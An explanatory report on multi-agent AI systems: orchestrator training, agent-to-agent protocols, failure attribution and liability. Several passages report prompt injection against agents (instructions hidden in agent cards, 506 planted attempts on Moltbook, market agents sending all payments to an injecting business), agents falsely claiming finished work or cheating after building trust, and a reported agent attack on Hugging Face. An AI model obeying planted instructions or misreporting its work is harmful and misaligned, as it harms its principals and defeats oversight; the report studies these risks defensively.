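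The paper argues that such agents should remember how others have treated them. In its example, A can first give up 0.1 to provide B with a benefit of 1, and B can later provide A with a benefit of 9 without losing anything. If agents respond only to the current state, A has no reason to help, and the best stable outcome is worth 9 to A and 5 to B. If B helps only those who have helped it, A helps, and they get 8.9 and 6, raising the total from 14 to 14.9. The example is favorable because B loses nothing by returning the help. The model also assumes that every agent knows what all the others can do and what they would lose by doing it.

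### Training the orchestrator

Other developers train the orchestrator but not the subagents. In *MAS-Orchestra*, Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026) treat each subagent as a function that the orchestrator can call without knowing how it works. For each question, the orchestrator writes a complete plan that names the subagents, gives each one a goal and specifies where each output goes. A program with fixed rules then runs the plan.

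To train the orchestrator, the system samples several plans for the same question, runs them all, and gives each plan 1 point if its final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. It then makes the plans that beat the group's average more likely. COMA also compares an outcome with an average, but it varies one agent's action at a time. This system compares whole plans, so a good assignment in a failed plan gets no credit.

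Ke and colleagues report better results on mathematics and on questions that require several facts or a search, with more than ten times the efficiency of strong competing systems. They also found that using several agents often helped little, even on hard competition mathematics. Users can therefore choose a setting that limits the orchestrator to at most one subagent.

The orchestrator sees none of the partial results. If a subagent discovers halfway through that the billing program needs a different layout, that finding reaches the app's agent only if the orchestrator connected the two agents in its original plan. Planning everything at once makes training simpler, but it works better for questions whose structure is clear from the start than for long software projects.

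Moonshot used a similar division to train Kimi K2.5. The orchestrator learned by reinforcement learning while the subagents stayed frozen, which avoided the problem of teammates changing as it learned. Orchestrators tend to fall back on doing everything in sequence, so Moonshot gave extra reward early in training for running subagents in parallel. The company reported that this made some jobs up to 4.5 times faster than with a single agent, though another orchestrator saved more time in *SwarmBench*.

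| System | What training changes | What stays fixed | Who decides at run time | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGRPO | The collaborating models | The procedure and division of labor | Each model, for its own part | Better joint writing and code |
| *History Matters* | When agents delegate | How each agent does its tasks | The agents, within the delegation rules | A higher total in a worked example |
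| MAS-Orchestra | The orchestrator | The subagents | The orchestrator, once, before work starts | Higher accuracy at lower cost |
| Kimi K2.5 | The orchestrator | The subagents | The orchestrator, throughout the job | Up to 4.5 times faster |

Execution remains centralized under a trained orchestrator, even when its subagents run in parallel. Centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) discards the central component after training, whereas MAS-Orchestra and Kimi K2.5 keep it and train only that component. At run time, the orchestrator still assigns the work and depends on the information that reaches it. Training may teach it to write better briefs or ask better questions, but training can't supply a fact that a subagent left out of its report.

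### Partners from outside the training group

Conventions work only between agents that share them. If the server's agent trained with a partner that always expects cents, it may have stopped stating the unit. If it is then paired with a new agent that expects dollars, it could do worse than an agent that never had a convention and so writes everything down.

Lowe and colleagues encountered a version of this in competitive games, where agents learned to exploit the habits of particular opponents and failed when the opponents changed. They trained several policies for each agent and picked one at random for every game, so that no agent could rely on the others' habits. The same precaution should help cooperating agents, though they would need to communicate somewhat more, because an agent that works with many kinds of partners can assume less about each of them.

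## Agents that belong to different organizations

Partners from outside the training group often also work for a different organization. Suppose the company in the running example bought its old billing program from a supplier that keeps the code private, so only the supplier's agent can read it. The company's orchestrator still needs to know which data layout the program requires, but it has to ask the supplier's agent, which it cannot direct.

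### Why companies rarely share an orchestrator

An orchestrator inside one company can read a subagent's transcript, change its instructions or replace it, but it can do none of this to a supplier's agent. The supplier could grant access, but the transcript might contain code the supplier sells or details about other customers. The two agents also act for different principals. The company wants a cheap change to the layout, and the supplier may prefer to sell an upgrade.

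Alonso and colleagues assume an impartial center. If two companies' agents shared an orchestrator that one company owned, the other company would expect it to favor its owner. A neutral third party could run the orchestrator if both companies gave it their data and the right to decide, but few companies would give up that much without merging.

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because coordinating independent people through prices has costs, such as discovering the prices and negotiating a contract for each exchange. An employer avoids many of these costs by directing employees, but direction gets less efficient as the firm grows. A firm therefore expands until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market. Oliver Williamson later studied which transactions are risky to leave to a market,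 especially those that require investments useful only with one partner. For example, if a company builds its app around a layout that only one supplier supports, that supplier can raise its price afterwards, and no contract anticipates every such case.

Tomašev and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI agents. An agent can do a task itself or give it to a subagent whose abilities it knows, an outside agent it has come to trust, or an unfamiliar agent. They expect less negotiation and delay when a task is routine and easy to monitor. For high-stakes work, checking an AI agent may cost so much that using a human is cheaper. Coase's theory doesn't predict whether firms will shrink as a result, because agents can also make work cheaper inside the firm.

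Companies can share rules without sharing an orchestrator. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. One organization may govern every agent, several organizations may accept a common framework, or agents may meet on the open internet with no authority over them all. An online marketplace, as an example of a common framework, can suspend a seller's agent for breaking the rules, but it doesn't plan the seller's work.

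### One request through Agent2Agent

Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could exchange work without a custom connection for each pair. The agent that asks is the client, and the agent that does the work is the server. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains the first stable version for developers. In the example, a request would go as follows:

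1. The orchestrator downloads the supplier's agent card from a standard location on the supplier's website. The card lists the agent's skills, its network addresses, the protocol versions it supports and the ways a client can prove its identity.
2. The orchestrator checks the card's digital signature, if there is one, and identifies itself by one of the listed methods. Anyone can read the card, but the address that accepts work should admit only authorized clients.
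3. The orchestrator sends its question about the layout and the unit for prices. The supplier's agent can answer a simple question at once. For longer work, it creates a task with its own identification number.
4. The task goes from "submitted" to "working". The orchestrator can ask about it at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or supply an address where the supplier's agent can send them.
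5. If the supplier's agent needs more information or an approval, it pauses the task and explains what is missing.
6. The supplier's agent delivers the layout as an "artifact", the protocol's word for a result, and marks the task completed. A task can also end as failed, canceled or rejected. Once it has ended, it accepts no more messages, so a further question needs a new task.

When an agent pauses a task for approval and its orchestrator is itself working for another agent, the orchestrator can pause its own task too and pass the request up the chain until it reaches somebody able to answer. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare notes that pausing a task for approval does not authorize anything, and that passwords or keys should travel by a separate route, since every agent in the chain could otherwise read them.

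The signature on the card shows only that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a certain key signed it. The client must still decide whether to trust the organization behind the key. Ghumare cites warnings from the security company Palo Alto Networks about cards that copy a trusted card and change only the address, and about cards whose descriptions contain instructions aimed at the client's model.

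### What the client cannot see

A2A is designed to let agents cooperate using only their declared abilities and the information they exchange, without revealing their plans, memory or tools. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this "opaque execution". Jones and Blount (2026) argue in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* that a client needs only a stable contract for assigning work and following the result. The supplier can then change its model or rearrange its tools without disrupting clients, and its code stays private.

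The client therefore loses free access to transcripts, the remedy for biased reports that helped an orchestrator most in the economic model. If the supplier's agent reports that nobody can change the layout, the orchestrator has no record to check the claim against. It can ask for evidence, such as a sample file to test, or ask a competing supplier. The two companies also cannot follow Yan's advice to share full traces, although they have even more unstated assumptions to reconcile than two subagents do.

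An agent's honest answer can still mislead an agent from another organization. Reid and colleagues point out that organizations often use the same word with different meanings, so a field named "deadline" or "authorised" can satisfy a shared format while each side reads it differently. A price field containing 2000 would fit the format whether the supplier meant dollars or cents. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies agree beforehand on what important terms mean and test their agents together.

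### Connections to tools and payments

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Each tool has a described input and output, and the application that uses it controls the connection. Jones and Blount illustrate the difference between MCP and A2A with a restaurant's agent that urgently needs an ingredient. The agent uses MCP to read the restaurant's own inventory and A2A to ask suppliers' agents for prices. A supplier's agent might exchange several messages about the request and suggest a substitute, which an inventory database would not do.

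The two protocols have recently diverged further in how they handle memory. In the version the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released on July 28, each request contains everything needed to process it, so any copy of a server can answer. A tool that has to keep track of earlier steps can issue a reference number, which the model includes in its next call. In A2A, the protocol itself keeps track of each job as a task, which may stay open for hours.

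The boundary between agents and tools is still not sharp. Jones and Blount say that an A2A agent with a simple skill could also appear as an MCP tool. *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Protocol*, from the documentation for the Strands Agents software kit, includes code that wraps a remote calculator agent as a tool and gives it to an agent named "orchestrator".

Neither protocol settles payments. In the restaurant example, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supplies proof that somebody authorized the purchase. Its documentation describes signed digital records, called mandates, that reveal any later tampering. A checkout mandate, for instance, refers to the specific items in a purchase. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, version 0.2 lets an agent buy things while the user is away, following instructions the user approved in advance. If the supplier charged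 for a new layout, a mandate could prove that the company had agreed to pay for it, but not that the company needed it.

### Announced support and actual use

Google no longer governs A2A or AP2. A2A went to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, absorbed IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol that August, and on August 17, 2026 moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP.

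| Protocol | Connects | Version | Governing body | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | An agent with another company's agent | 1.0 (March 2026) | Agentic AI Foundation | Over 150 supporting organizations |
| MCP | An agent with tools and data | July 28, 2026 release | Agentic AI Foundation | Over 400 million software downloads a month |
| AP2 | A purchase with proof of permission | 0.2 (April 2026) | FIDO Alliance | Over 60 supporting organizations |

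PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard contribute agentic commerce standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that the alliance is reviewing AP2 and a Mastercard framework to write specifications for purchases that agents initiate. Another working group will address how people can securely authorize agents to act for them. This work began in April 2026, so AP2 is better understood as a contribution to a future standard than a finished one.

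The published figures measure different things, and none of them measures work between companies. The MCP download count comes from Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) and probably includes many repeated downloads by automated systems. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the Agentic AI Foundation grew from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 in under a year, but an organization can join without using A2A. The number of A2A supporters is also unclear. In April, Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 organizations, while Google claimed "over 100" companies the same month, though the two may have counted differently. The Linux Foundation's figure was the same in August.

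Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes how Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, uses A2A to give long-running tasks to agents inside apps. Tencent is connecting WeChat to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers, so that a user can ask the assistant to send a message or start a call. These examples are better evidence than a list of supporters because the agents belong to different companies. The announcement gives no figures for how many people use the feature or how often it works.

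Reid and colleagues found much less activity when they consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026. Organizations had many agents but rarely designed them to coordinate, apart from coding tools that start their own subagents. The researchers had yet to see a company deliberately connect agents from several business functions through an explicit protocol. Agents that dealt with outsiders usually had narrow jobs, and the other party was often a person. For example, Pactum's agents negotiate for Walmart, but people still negotiate for its suppliers. The consultations covered only a selection of firms, so they don't contradict the foundation's examples, but they do suggest that such examples were still exceptions.

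### A protocol between equals can carry orders

Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) calls A2A "critical infrastructure for horizontal, peer-to-peer collaboration". If companies used A2A that way, its growth would be evidence of a shift away from orchestrators.

The A2A protocol is better suited to delegation. Only the client can start a task, and it can ask the server to cancel one. The server decides how to do the work and reports back. Two agents can each take both roles and give each other tasks, but A2A doesn't require this. A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* describes agents communicating "as peers", but its main example is a car repair shop where a manager agent assigns a job to a mechanic agent.

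The uses described so far follow the same pattern. Celia passes work to an app's agent and can control the app's screen through it. Microsoft (2026) lets developers place a remote A2A agent inside their own workflow, in a sequence, in parallel with others or in a group chat. They can also swap it for a local agent without changing the code that calls it. Only the group chat looks much like peer coordination. An orchestrator can therefore direct subagents in three companies through a protocol that gives no company authority over another.

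Unlike most subagents, a remote agent can reject a task on its owner's behalf. The relationship resembles a purchase order, where the customer says what it wants and the supplier can either decline or accept and choose how to do the work. A2A spreads delegation between separately owned agents, but the evidence for a wider move to peer coordination is weak. Better evidence would be a count of tasks in which two companies' agents take turns as client and server, or settle a joint decision that neither could impose.

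### Whether to believe a message

A2A can deliver a message reliably even when the message is false. Agents describe their own skills on their cards, and Ghumare notes that the protocol has neither a standard registry nor a fixed meaning for each skill. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may claim to have finished a job when it has not, or behave honestly through many small exchanges and then cheat on a large one.

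Reputation records could discourage this, but only if a cheating agent can't return under a new name. Another proposal is for agents to prove narrow claims cryptographically. For example, a buyer's agent could prove that it has enough money without revealing its balance. This works for facts that a trusted system already records, but it would do little to verify a claim about how difficult a layout is to change.

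Messages can also contain hidden instructions. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow. If an agent obeys such instructions and repeats them to its partners, the attack can spread through companies that have no direct relationship, and each company sees only a small oddity in its own logs. Reid and colleagues suggest having a separate agent, without permission to act, rephrase outside text before a more powerful agent reads it. Rephrasing may disrupt an attack, but it adds a handoff at which details can be lost.

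### Who may commit whom

An agent can prove which company it belongs to and still lack permission to sign a contract for that company. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) argues that broad credentials suit agents poorly because each task is short and different from the last. An agent should be able to prove whom it represents and what it may do for the current task, in a form that another company can check without relying on a common issuer. A2A leaves access rules to each agent's owner.

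Permissions can also change during a negotiation. Reid and colleagues imagine a buyer that authorizes its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through a negotiation that lasts several days, the buyer notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Inside one company, a manager could reverse the order, but here the seller may already have set the goods aside, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

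A check right before the purchase would have prevented this. Both agents could also restate the terms before they commit, so that the people responsible could notice a misunderstanding. The marketplace could also allow a cooling-off period. These measures slow the deal, so they make most sense for actions that are expensive or hard to undo. Tomašev and colleagues likewise want tighter control over irreversible tasks, such as executing a trade, than over drafting an email.

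Long chains of delegation make the problem harder. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organizations, where it means the range of orders a person follows without question. This zone is wide for current AI agents, which tend to comply with anything that doesn't break a clear rule. If the company's agent asks the supplier's agent for a quick fix, and the supplier's agent passes the request to a contractor's agent, each may add a small misreading that the next accepts. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question an ambiguous request or ask a person to confirm it. But an agent that did this too often would lose much of the speed that made delegation attractive.

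### How disputes end

A2A has no task state for disputed work. "Completed" means that the server has reported the task finished. If the company finds that the layout it received breaks its app, it cannot reopen the task. It can start a new one, but the supplier's agent may again respond that the first answer was right.

Companies therefore have to settle disputes outside the protocol. Reid and colleagues recommend contracts that name an arbitrator, define what counts as evidence and set a period for canceling valuable deals. These procedures run at human speed, and in the meantime the agents may have made dozens of further commitments based on the disputed one. An arbitrator also needs records from both sides. Each company normally keeps its own log, so the framework would have to connect the logs and make any alteration visible. Each company could sign its agents' records, but a signature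 shows only that the company stands by the record and doesn't settle who is liable for a mistake.

### Markets of agents

Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested agents trading for different principals in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market. One experiment had 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. Each customer's agent received a request, such as a meal with certain dishes or a home-improvement job, then searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, compared offers and paid. The researchers measured success as the purchases' value to the customers minus the price paid.

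The best models came close to the highest possible score, but only when the search function showed them the right businesses. Results got much worse as the market grew. All the models also strongly favored the first offer they received, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. Businesses in such a market would have good reason to invest in speed at the expense of quality. A deadline like the one in Smith's auctions would help if the customer's agent saw no offers until the deadline had passed.

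Some agents were also easy to manipulate. When a business planted instructions in its messages, GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to that business, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in the study. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may choose more carefully. Search will probably remain important even as models improve, because an agent can't buy from a business it doesn't find. Although the market had no orchestrator, whoever ran the search function had considerable influence over which businesses succeeded.

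Trading partners can also damage a resource they all depend on. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a renewable resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted it quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available. Telling one company's agent to hold back does not solve this, because the other companies' agents can take what it leaves.

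Markets can become unstable for a similar reason. If thousands of customers' agents switch to the cheapest insurer on the same day, that insurer may raise its price, causing them all to switch again. Reid and colleagues suggest mandatory delays or automatic pauses, like those on stock exchanges, and quotas for shared resources. No single trader can impose these measures on the others, so the market needs an operator with authority over all of them, even if that operator never assigns tasks.

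## Finding which agent caused an error and who answers for it

A developer repairing a system inside one company needs to know which agent caused a failure, and so does an arbitrator in a dispute between two companies. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the agent and the step that caused a multi-agent system to fail.

### The decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive mistake in a way that many later studies use. An agent's mistake in a failed run is decisive if replacing that action with a correct one, and letting the later steps adjust, makes the task succeed.

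In symbols, Z(τ) is 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ′ is the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected. The error (i, t) is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. A run can contain several decisive errors, and the earliest one counts as the cause.

Suppose the customer in the running example has told the orchestrator that the old billing program counts in cents, and the run goes as follows:

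1. The orchestrator tells the server's agent to store prices the way the billing program does.
2. The orchestrator tells the app's agent to display the price that the server sends.
3. The server's agent stores prices in cents.
4. The app's agent writes code that displays the number as dollars.
5. The orchestrator merges the halves and reports the job finished without running them together.

The app shows a $20 item at $2,000. The task would have succeeded if the orchestrator had mentioned cents at step 2, the app's agent had asked about the unit at step 4, or the orchestrator had tested the product at step 5. Step 3 was not a mistake, because the billing program needs cents. The decisive error is therefore the orchestrator's vague brief at step 2.

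This is easy to work out from one ordered log if it includes what each agent received. If the log contains only the code and reports that the subagents produced, the first visible mistake is at step 4, and the app's agent appears to be at fault. The agent did have a chance to ask. Tomašev and colleagues use the aviation term "authority gradient" for a gap in rank that makes seniors assume too much about what juniors know and keeps juniors from speaking up. They expect a similar effect between AI agents, because a subagent trained to follow instructions may be reluctant to challenge them.

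### The same failure between peers

Now suppose the two agents work as peers, each with its own log and clock. A shared file specifies the data format, initially with prices in dollars. The server's log shows its agent changing the file to cents at 10:03, and the app's log shows its agent reading the file at 10:04. If both clocks are right, the app's agent read "cents" and ignored it. But if the server's clock runs two minutes slow, the change came at 10:05. In that case the app's agent read "dollars" and did nothing wrong, and the server's agent caused the error by changing the format without telling anyone.

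Shared edits can also destroy evidence. If the app's agent later saves an old copy of the file, the word "cents" disappears. Unless the store keeps earlier versions, an investigator can't tell who removed it, or whether it was ever there.

This definition of a decisive error fits peers less well, because Zhang and colleagues assume that exactly one agent acts at each step. If two peers choose different units at the same moment, and either could have prevented the mismatch by asking first, the run has two decisive errors, neither of which came first.

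### Disagreement about the cause

Two investigators with the same complete log may still blame different agents if they define the failure differently. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places the failure at the step where it becomes inevitable, so a later agent whose job is to catch a mistake is at fault for missing it. If a separate testing agent had approved the merged product at step 5, the tester would be at fault under this definition, although the orchestrator's brief would still be at fault under the first.

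Such choices may partly explain why estimates of the share of failures attributed to orchestrators differ so much. In a study of four systems, Zhu and colleagues attributed 67.7 percent of failures to the orchestrator. Chen and colleagues studied different systems and attributed 18 to 29 percent to orchestrators and planners.

Experts are often unsure too. Three of them spent 84 hours labeling the 184 failure logs in Who&When, the benchmark Zhang and colleagues published with their definition, and each was uncertain about 15 to 30 percent of the labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several defensible explanations. According to *DeFA* (2026), some failures in a newer benchmark also have more than one acceptable answer.

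A developer needs to know what kind of mistake occurred as well as where. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures in 1,642 runs into 14 types, which form three groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent ignores its role or does not know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent withholds information or fails to ask for clarification |
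| Verification | 23.5% | An agent ends the job too early or checks it badly |

In the orchestrated run, step 4 belongs to the second group and step 5 to the third. Errors in the largest group are often the fault of whoever designed the system, so a method that must name an agent will sometimes blame an agent for the designer's mistake. The models in the study included GPT-4 and Claude 3, and the proportions may differ for current models.

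In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) added 20 types of failure between agents that act for different principals. In more than 2,500 runs, they found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against the source. A false statement by one company's agent can therefore spread far before anyone looks for its origin.

### Reading the log with a model

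The simplest automatic method is to give a language model the log and ask which agent was at fault. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions with GPT-4o. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the agent, with 53.5 percent accuracy, and reading step by step was best for identifying the step, with 14.2 percent.

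No single version achieved both figures. Reading the whole log identified the right step 8.7 percent of the time on average, less than the 11.6 percent expected from random guessing. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three versions almost never identified the right step.

*Beyond Individual Intelligence*, the May 2026 survey, lists 29 attribution methods. Some learn from many failed runs, some follow a fixed diagnostic procedure, and others estimate what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. The survey concludes that general-purpose models cannot reliably attribute failures just by reading long logs.

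Results had improved considerably by October. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) compared eight methods on 1,228 failed runs, all using the same model, Jev, which did not have the correct answers to the tasks. The paper's own method, also called BLADE, was the most accurate, or tied for most accurate, at naming the step that caused the failure on all five sets of runs.

| Failed runs | Type of system | Right agent | Right step |
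|---|---|---|---|
| Natural failures | Orchestrator with fixed specialists (Magentic-One) | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Natural failures | Teams assembled for each task | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Injected errors | Orchestrator with fixed specialists (Magentic-One) | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Injected errors | Debate | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| Injected errors | Pipeline | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Average of the five sets | | 66.8% | 57.6% |

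The natural failures are the original Who&When logs, and most of the progress on them seems to come from changing the model. GPT-4o, reading the whole log without the correct answers, had a step accuracy of 13.5 percent on the assembled teams and 3.5 percent on Magentic-One. Jev, using the same approach, reached 50.0 and 24.1 percent. BLADE's additional analysis added 4 and 7 percentage points to Jev's results.

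The injected errors come from Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes as a set of 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. A run was kept only if it then failed. This method makes the true cause much more certain, but it probably also makes the error easier to find. BLADE identified the right step in 80.9 percent of Magentic-One's injected failures but only 31.0 percent of its natural ones.

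Run length may explain part of that gap, since BLADE's accuracy on the injected failures fell to 56.1 percent when agents took more than seven steps. In 636 of the 811 injected Magentic-One runs, the orchestrator's record of its own instructions revealed which step had changed, so Guo and colleagues removed the record before testing. For a real failure in a similar system, a developer should expect accuracy closer to 31 percent.

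More complete logs also make it easier to find the cause of a failure. Chen and colleagues collected logs of 220 failures that include each agent's inputs and details of the system's setup. An investigating agent given the correct answers identified the right agent in 66 percent of cases and the right step in 30 percent. Without the agents' inputs, these figures fell to 56 and 19 percent. They also judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21 percent of the original Who&When cases, because those logs contain only outputs.

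### Replaying the run with one step changed

In replay, a developer applies the definition directly by restoring the system to the moment before the suspected step, correcting that step and letting the run continue. COMA, the training method described earlier, makes a similar comparison but uses a critic's estimates instead of reruns.

Replay has produced modest gains so far. In the study by Chen and colleagues, it raised step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 percent when the investigator had the correct answer to the task, and from 26.1 to 27.6 percent when it did not. Their system mostly replayed single steps, and a more thorough search might do better.

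One replay is also weak evidence because, as *InconLens* emphasizes, the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next with identical inputs. Suppose a system succeeds in 30 percent of its runs. If a developer changes an irrelevant step and reruns the system once, the change will seem to fix the problem 30 percent of the time. Five successes in a row would occur by chance only about 0.2 percent of the time (0.3⁵), but rerunning a long job five times is expensive.

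An orchestrated system is usually easier to replay, since one program started all the agents and can restore them together. To replay the peer exchange, a developer has to restore both agents' contexts and the shared file to the same moment, and that requires knowing the order of events, which was in doubt. Under either architecture, a developer can't safely replay some actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

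### Recording where information came from

A system can avoid some of this investigation by recording provenance, meaning which message, file or test result each decision relied on. In the peer example, a record that the app's agent had read version 7 of the format file would establish the order of events, whatever the clocks showed.

BLADE reconstructs such links after a failure. On four sets of runs, adding the links to the log changed step accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.5 points. When Jev also judged whether each agent had used its source correctly, accuracy rose by another 2.4 to 3.4 points. On three of the four sets, checking about a fifth of the handoffs worked at least as well as checking them all.

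One of the failed runs shows why provenance links are not enough. A program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeated the mistake. A provenance record would correctly link the final answer to the program, which had made no error. To find the fault, somebody has to compare the program's output with what the next agent wrote.

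### Whether an orchestrator makes errors easier to trace

A single ordered log should make attribution easier, and BLADE's results on injected errors fit that expectation, with step accuracy of 80.9 percent for Magentic-One and 56.6 percent for the debate system. But the two systems' runs also differed in other ways, so the gap can't be credited to the orchestrator. Chen and colleagues found nearly the same step accuracy, 29.6 to 30.8 percent, for a fixed team under an orchestrator, teams assembled for each task, and a single coding agent, but none of these is a peer-to-peer system.

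Neither study is a controlled comparison of architectures. That would require the same model to do the same tasks under an orchestrator and among peers, with the same errors injected into both.

An orchestrator's mistakes may be especially hard to find, since a bad plan may look reasonable until the subagents have carried it out. In Magentic-One, the decisive errors were concentrated in the early steps, when the orchestrator was planning and assigning work. The investigator located only 8 percent of the errors in the first third of a run, compared with 52 percent in the last third.

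For improving a system, finding the overall pattern of failures matters more than attributing each one correctly. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures in Magentic-One, though they were wrong about many individual cases. That would be little help to a company that has to pay for one particular failure.

### Teams that share one reward

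If nobody can tell which member of a team did poor work, rewards can depend only on the joint result. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström analyzed how this affects members' effort.

Suppose *n* workers produce an output equal to the sum of their efforts, and an effort of *a* costs a worker *a*²/2. At the margin, a unit of effort adds 1 to the output and costs the worker *a*, so the efficient effort is *a* = 1. If the workers split the output equally, each receives only 1/*n* of what extra effort adds, and stops at *a* = 1/*n*.

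| Workers | Effort each | Total output | Output minus cost of effort | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.875 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 |

Total output stays at 1 no matter how many workers join. Unequal shares don't solve the problem, because every worker would need to receive the full value of any extra output, and the team can divide that output only once. Holmström proved that under any rule that always divides exactly the whole output among the members, at least one of them won't choose the efficient effort.

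An outside party who does none of the work can solve this by keeping what the team doesn't receive. Suppose each of four workers gets 1 if the output reaches 4, and the outsider keeps everything if it falls short. A worker who expects the others to do their part gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 by supplying full effort, and at best 0 by supplying less. The outsider doesn't need to know who did poor work. The scheme has two weaknesses. The outsider profits when the team narrowly fails, so has a motive to make it fail, and a worker who expects the others to do nothing will also do nothing.

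The argument mostly does not apply to agents that share a training reward. The reward is a number, so a designer can give all of it to every agent. Each agent then gets the full benefit of any improvement, as each worker would need to, and no outsider is necessary. The designer still has to work out which agent's actions earned the reward.

It also applies when companies divide real money. Suppose four suppliers' agents build one product for a shared fee, and each supplier decides how much testing to pay for. With an equal split, each supplier pays for all of its own testing but gets only a quarter of the benefit. The customer could act as the outsider by paying only if the whole product passes. Charging the supplier at fault would be fairer, but it depends on identifying that supplier correctly. At BLADE's average accuracy of 66.8 percent, the customer would charge the wrong supplier or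 nobody in about one failure in three.

### Who has to pay

An AI agent has no money and no legal personality, so anyone it harms has to make a claim against a person or an organization. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the suggestion that Air Canada's chatbot was responsible for its own actions in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), and ordered the airline to compensate a customer the chatbot had misinformed about a discount. When all the agents belong to one company, identifying the one at fault therefore matters much less for liability than for repairs.

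That may hold even for a large, self-organized group of agents. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, described earlier. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This claim concerns the company's precautions, so it doesn't appear to depend on which agent broke in first.

Liability is harder to assign when one company's orchestrator directs another company's agent. Many legal systems hold employers responsible for their employees' negligence but usually don't hold customers responsible for an independent contractor's, largely because an employer controls how the work is done. By analogy, a company whose orchestrator dictates every step would be more responsible for the agent's errors than one that asks for a result and leaves the method to the supplier. The orchestrator's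 company could also be liable for its own carelessness, such as a brief that leaves out the cents. The contract between the two companies will often determine which of them ultimately bears the loss.

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes this easier for some victims. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies settle their shares among themselves. A court can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, so companies have a good reason to keep logs. The directive covers harm to individuals but not a business's lost sales, so the company with the $2,000 price tag would have to rely on its contracts.

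In the United States, the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Under such a rule, people would bring claims against the model's developer even when another company had written the instructions. If the orchestrator and the subagent ran on models from different developers, a court might still have to decide which model's action caused the harm.

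When several companies' agents act as peers, there may be no decisive error. In the earlier example of customers' agents that all switch insurers at once, correcting any one agent's choice would have changed almost nothing, so by the definition above none of them caused the failure. Each owner could also argue that its agent behaved reasonably. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that no existing organization is in a position to deal with some of the risks from interacting agents. In such cases, the market-wide delays and pauses described earlier are likely to be more useful than looking for one agent at fault.

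### Clear responsibility and hidden faults

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* counts clear assignment of responsibility among the strengths of central orchestration. Orchestration does make it clear who answers to the customer, because the customer has one company to complain to. But it can make it harder to find out who caused the fault, because the customer sees only the combined result. The orchestrator's owner may also hold the only complete log, and has an interest in how others interpret it.

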